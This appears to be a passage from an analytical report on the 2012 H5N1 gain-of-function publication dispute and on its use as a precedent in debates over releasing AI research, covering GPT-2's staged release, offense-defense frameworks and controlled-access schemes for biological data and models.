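Scientists have used this kind of knowledge in surveillance. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued an inventory of genetic changes in H5N1 that surveillance laboratories should look for. When the virus spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, government scientists checked samples from cows and infected farm workers for known signs of adaptation to mammals. The two papers contributed to what scientists knew about those signs, but so did much other research, and it is hard to say how much worse the checks would have been without the two papers.

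The cattle outbreak also gave the six dissenters some support. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus entered the herds in late 2023, but officials confirmed it there only in March 2024, after veterinarians had investigated sick cows. Few people had been testing cattle for flu, and a better list of dangerous genetic changes is useful only if there are samples to check. The CDC also went beyond genetic signs by testing a virus from an infected farm worker in ferrets to see how well it spread.

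Others doubted the medical benefits. In December 2013, 56 scientists wrote to the president of the European Commission asking for an analysis of the risks and benefits of such research. They saw little evidence that it was critical to evaluating new drugs and argued, based on 25 years of work on HIV, that only clinical trials could show whether an antiviral worked. Shinomiya and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the risks of the whole field had become clearer, while its benefits seemed "less apparent". But they were thinking largely of the COVID-19 pandemic and experiments on coronaviruses, so their conclusion applies only indirectly to the two H5N1 papers.

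Most of this evidence concerns the value of doing the experiments rather than the value of publishing them in full. Surveillance laboratories could have used the same details under controlled access if anyone had managed to build a system for it. To justify open publication, one would need to show that the papers helped people such a system would have left out, such as the unknown newcomers Vincent Racaniello had in mind, but nobody seems to have measured this.

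There is no publicly known case of anyone misusing either paper. This counts against anyone who expected misuse within a few years, but it is weak evidence about smaller risks. If the chance of misuse had been 1% a year from 2012, the probability of seeing none in the next 14 years would have been about 87%. A catastrophe would have been bad enough to make even that risk worth worrying about, so the lack of known misuse does not show that the majority was right.

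### US policy since 2012

US policy has moved from overseeing such experiments towards refusing to pay for them. The 2013 rules set seven criteria for funding, including that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for work that could make certain flu viruses and coronaviruses more dangerous. The health department resumed this funding in December 2017 under a new framework, but Epstein reports that the department reviewed only four projects under that framework in seven years. A broader policy followed in 2024. In 2025, after an executive order, the NIH began cutting off or suspending money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026)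 issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for research likely to increase a pathogen's transmissibility or change which species it infects, among other outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. On its face, this would cover both H5N1 studies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept a hold on projects that NIH had already flagged until the agencies had issued guidance and set up an independent review body. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. The policy is much less strict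 about publication. Funders can attach conditions on sharing information to a grant, but journal editors need only "consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more stringently than usual.

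## Use of the case in debates on publishing AI research, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible news story from a two-sentence prompt. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. This annoyed many AI researchers, who normally share their work openly. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recounts that some accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, while others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI".

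OpenAI then tried staged release, in which a developer releases weaker versions of a model first and watches for misuse. Versions of GPT-2 with more parameters, the values adjusted during training, were more capable. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside research groups agreed to study the full model before its release.

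Their findings did not clearly favour release. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on detection alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already released. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is slightly worrying, because a developer who compares each model only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model by small steps.

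Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI finished the process anyway to give the field a complete test case. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed within the field, "you have to generate" the evidence. Others looked outside AI for examples. Crootof recommended learning from nuclear, life-science and cryptography researchers. Like Michael Osterholm, she worried that researchers cannot take back what they publish, but she added that anyone who applied this concern too strictly would never release anything.

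### What AI writers took from the H5N1 case

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organizations, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss whether reviewing AI research before publication was workable. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the discussion. In December 2020 the Partnership's staff published an article on the H5N1 dispute, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets*.

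Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (May 2021) cites that article and encourages AI researchers to explore whether they need a body like the NSABB. It expresses the hope that they will not wait for a disaster like the anthrax attacks that led to the board's creation. It also cautions that the board is American, so other countries would need their own, and that its influence is unclear because it reversed its advice on redaction before anyone could see whether the journals would follow it.

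There is a little more evidence on that last point than they suggest. The journals had already agreed to redaction if responsible scientists could get the missing details, but the access system failed. An AI board could face the same problem if it recommended restricted release and nobody was ready to manage the restrictions.

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used the case to ask who should decide what research is published. They examined a conference paper on software that predicts prison terms from Chinese court records, and found that the conference had no rules by which reviewers could have judged the paper's ethics. For comparison, they described Ron Fouchier's work and the Dutch government's demand that he apply for an export licence. They concluded that deciding what to publish is a philosophical problem as well as a legal one. They also praised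 OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, but noted that it was voluntary and that other organizations might not have the resources to do the same.

Their account of Fouchier is too simple. They count his paper among works that have been "censored", but the Dutch government granted the licence and *Science* published the paper in full. They also leave out both the NSABB and the Geneva meeting, which makes the dispute look like one scientist against one government, when much of the difficulty in 2012 came from several groups having a say.

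Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew nearly the opposite lesson to the Partnership on AI's. Their paper, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), is about AI systems that carry out research with little human supervision. It cites the H5N1 dispute and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as precedents for self-regulation which show that "dissemination may be restricted when faced with severe public health hazards".

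This claim is a brief part of an argument that openness may have to give way when AI makes dangerous discoveries easier. It is true in a narrow sense, since the journals did hold the papers for months. But both papers came out in full, so the case is a precedent against lasting restriction. It is also an odd example of self-regulation, because the scientists' own moratorium covered only experiments and the request for redaction came from the US government.

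These three discussions deal with the wider dispute and do not mention the Geneva meeting or its case against redaction and controlled access.

### A way to weigh publication

Whether a precedent from virology fits AI depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a framework for judging this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They thought the GPT-2 debate had borrowed too much from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw usually warns the maker and later publishes it. This practice often helps defenders because the maker can write a fix in weeks and send it to users over the internet.

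In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, researchers first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another research group would soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

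Publication helps defenders only if they did not already have the information and can use it, and if there is a working defence that they can spread at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest example of information that does not help defenders is the design of a uranium centrifuge, which helps someone make a bomb but does not help anyone build a better bunker. They are similarly doubtful about publishing how to make viruses that are hard to vaccinate against.

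The framework covers only the effect of publication on deliberate misuse. An appendix extends it to accidents, such as a laboratory with poor safety standards repeating dangerous work, but the framework leaves out the general benefits of open science. Someone could therefore accept that a paper helps attackers more than defenders and still think the paper is worth publishing.

### The Geneva claims and GPT-2 compared

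Shevlane and Dafoe did not apply their framework to the H5N1 dispute, so the comparison here is this report's own. It is clearer if the Geneva group's claims are taken separately.

The claims that a knowledgeable scientist could fill in the gaps and that much of the information was already public mainly concern experts. They do not show how much publication would help people in the Goldilocks zone, perhaps a competent microbiologist who had never worked on flu.

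If Andrew Easton was right that the work was too hard for amateurs, and experts did not need the details, hardly anyone would both need the details and be able to use them. If Arturo Casadevall was right that others could easily repeat the experiments, many people would. The two sides were in effect disagreeing about the size of this group, which neither had measured.

The defensive side of the argument gives the Geneva majority less support. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between alerting defenders to a danger and giving them something they can use against it. A redacted paper could have alerted defenders, as the US board had argued. The details could have helped them respond only if surveillance was good enough to use them, which the six dissenters on the board doubted. Flu is easier to defend against than HIV, Shevlane and Dafoe's example of a virus with no vaccine, though it takes months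 to make a new flu vaccine in quantity.

By this reasoning, controlled access looks better than full publication, since it would have given defenders the details without giving them to everyone. The Geneva group's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that controlled access could not work. If that claim was right, the choice was between helping both sides and helping neither, and using the framework to decide requires some estimate of how many people were on each side.

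OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, but by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and two master's students at Brown University had published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that one should count everyone who might misuse a model, not only the most capable. Releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, most helps people who could not afford to train it themselves.

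Defenders had less to gain from publication. OpenAI thought a working detection system would probably have to be at least 99.9% accurate, well above its own detector's 95%. Fake text also exploits people's ordinary trust in what they read, which a software update can't fix. Large technology companies would have to do much of the defending, and their AI researchers could probably have reached the same findings without OpenAI's help.

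The main difference was how much harm people expected. Misuse of GPT-2 would have meant more spam and propaganda, while the worst case for H5N1 was a pandemic. Shevlane and Dafoe note that greater potential harm raises the stakes of disclosure, whether publishing does more good or more harm. GPT-2's uneventful release is therefore poor evidence about how to handle a model that could do much more damage.

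*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides release decisions into what researchers publish, when, and to whom. The US board wanted to change what the journals printed and who got the rest, while the WHO group in Geneva changed only the timing. OpenAI used all three for GPT-2: it released smaller models first, spread the release over nine months, and gave chosen partners early access.

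### Controlled access tries again

Whittlestone and Ovadya also argued that if much more dangerous AI systems are likely soon, the field should develop procedures before it needs them. The US board had made a similar argument in March 2012, when it urged the government to build a controlled-access system for future papers. In 2025 *Science* published a paper on AI protein design that used such a system, which its authors had arranged with a nonprofit rather than the government.

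*Science* first rejected the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to *The Tech* (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Vincent Racaniello had raised the same objection to redacting the H5N1 papers. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a co-author, was not surprised by the rejection, since the team wanted to prevent people with bad intentions from replicating the work. *The Tech* reports that Horvitz endowed a nonprofit to decide how much to share with each applicant, and that *Science* had never used tiered access before.

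Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how researchers can get access to the data and code. They apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The authors have sorted the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they are, so an applicant can be given only some of them.

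The Geneva group had called the practical problems of controlled access "insurmountable". In the 2025 arrangement, a journal, a willing group of authors and a nonprofit overcame them for one paper. That case was probably easier, though, because the H5N1 details had to reach surveillance laboratories in many countries quickly, and some of those countries had supplied the viruses and expected to share in the results.

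Two proposals from early 2026 would apply controls more widely. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, want developers to set access to each tool according to its risk. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would start earlier, by controlling the data used to train such tools. They cite two biological AI models that did worse on some virus-related tasks when developers left certain viral data out of the training. Of their five proposed levels of control, the lowest would leave most biological data open, and the highest would cover data on changes that make likely pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity.

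The details that the US board wanted to remove from the H5N1 papers seem to belong at that highest level. But the proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not apply to papers that have been public since 2012.

Bloomfield and colleagues partly answer the Geneva group's fear of leaks. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing system and receive only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. Such a system might suit a large body of training data, which a scientist can analyse without seeing every entry. It would help less with a short list of genetic changes, because a surveillance laboratory has to know the changes to look for them, and anyone who has read a short list can pass it on.

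They also want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, raises the worry that the controls could cause delays early in an outbreak. The length of any delay would depend largely on how fast officials could lift the restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the levels would need revision if AI models could learn the dangerous abilities from less restricted data.

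The WHO also returned to the subject of publishing on 30 September 2025, when it met major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher, which posts papers before peer review. The Geneva group had met to decide what should happen to particular papers, whereas these participants compared how journals identify risky research, through authors' declarations, expert review and escalating difficult cases. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists AI among the things that make this work harder, and notes that authors can take risky papers to other outlets. The participants wanted journals to assess risks more consistently and to manage sensitive data and code better.

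### How far the analogy holds

Journals have much less control over AI than they had over the H5N1 papers. Two journals could keep those papers out of print by waiting, but an AI developer can post a model's weights and code on almost any website. One researcher quoted by the National Academies said that many people who build biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and have sidestepped the whole process.

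People can also use a model's weights more directly than a scientific paper. Misusing the H5N1 papers would have required a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model straight away on suitable computers. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* therefore concentrates on the software that AI researchers share.

This makes open release of a dangerous model riskier than publishing a paper about it, but it also makes restriction more practical. When OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper without the full model's weights, it in effect published a redacted version, and anyone who wanted the missing part had to pay to train a model. The more that costs, the weaker the Geneva argument that readers could fill the gap themselves. Developers can also let people use a model online without giving them a copy. Tomašev and colleagues recommend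 this for AI systems doing sensitive research, with identity checks and immediate loss of access for anyone who shows dangerous intent. A journal can't revoke access in this way once someone has read a paper. The Geneva objections apply much better to an AI paper that describes a cheap and simple method.

Companies hold many of the important results in AI, and their incentives differ from those of the H5N1 researchers. Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka wanted to publish, as academic scientists nearly always do. A company may profit from keeping its work secret, and the Partnership on AI's white paper notes that outsiders can't easily tell a real safety concern from an attempt to protect valuable technology. Crootof proposes that companies explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge the reasons. The scrutiny in 2012 went further, because the US board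 and the Geneva participants read both manuscripts in full, and neither the authors nor the journals had chosen the board. OpenAI picked the partners who studied GPT-2 and made the final decision itself.

AI also has no international body with the WHO's standing. The WHO's virus-sharing agreement gave it a reason to bring scientists from Indonesia and Viet Nam to the Geneva meeting, but the WHO could only advise. A similar meeting on AI could do no more than that, and its organizers would first have to persuade companies to show them the models.
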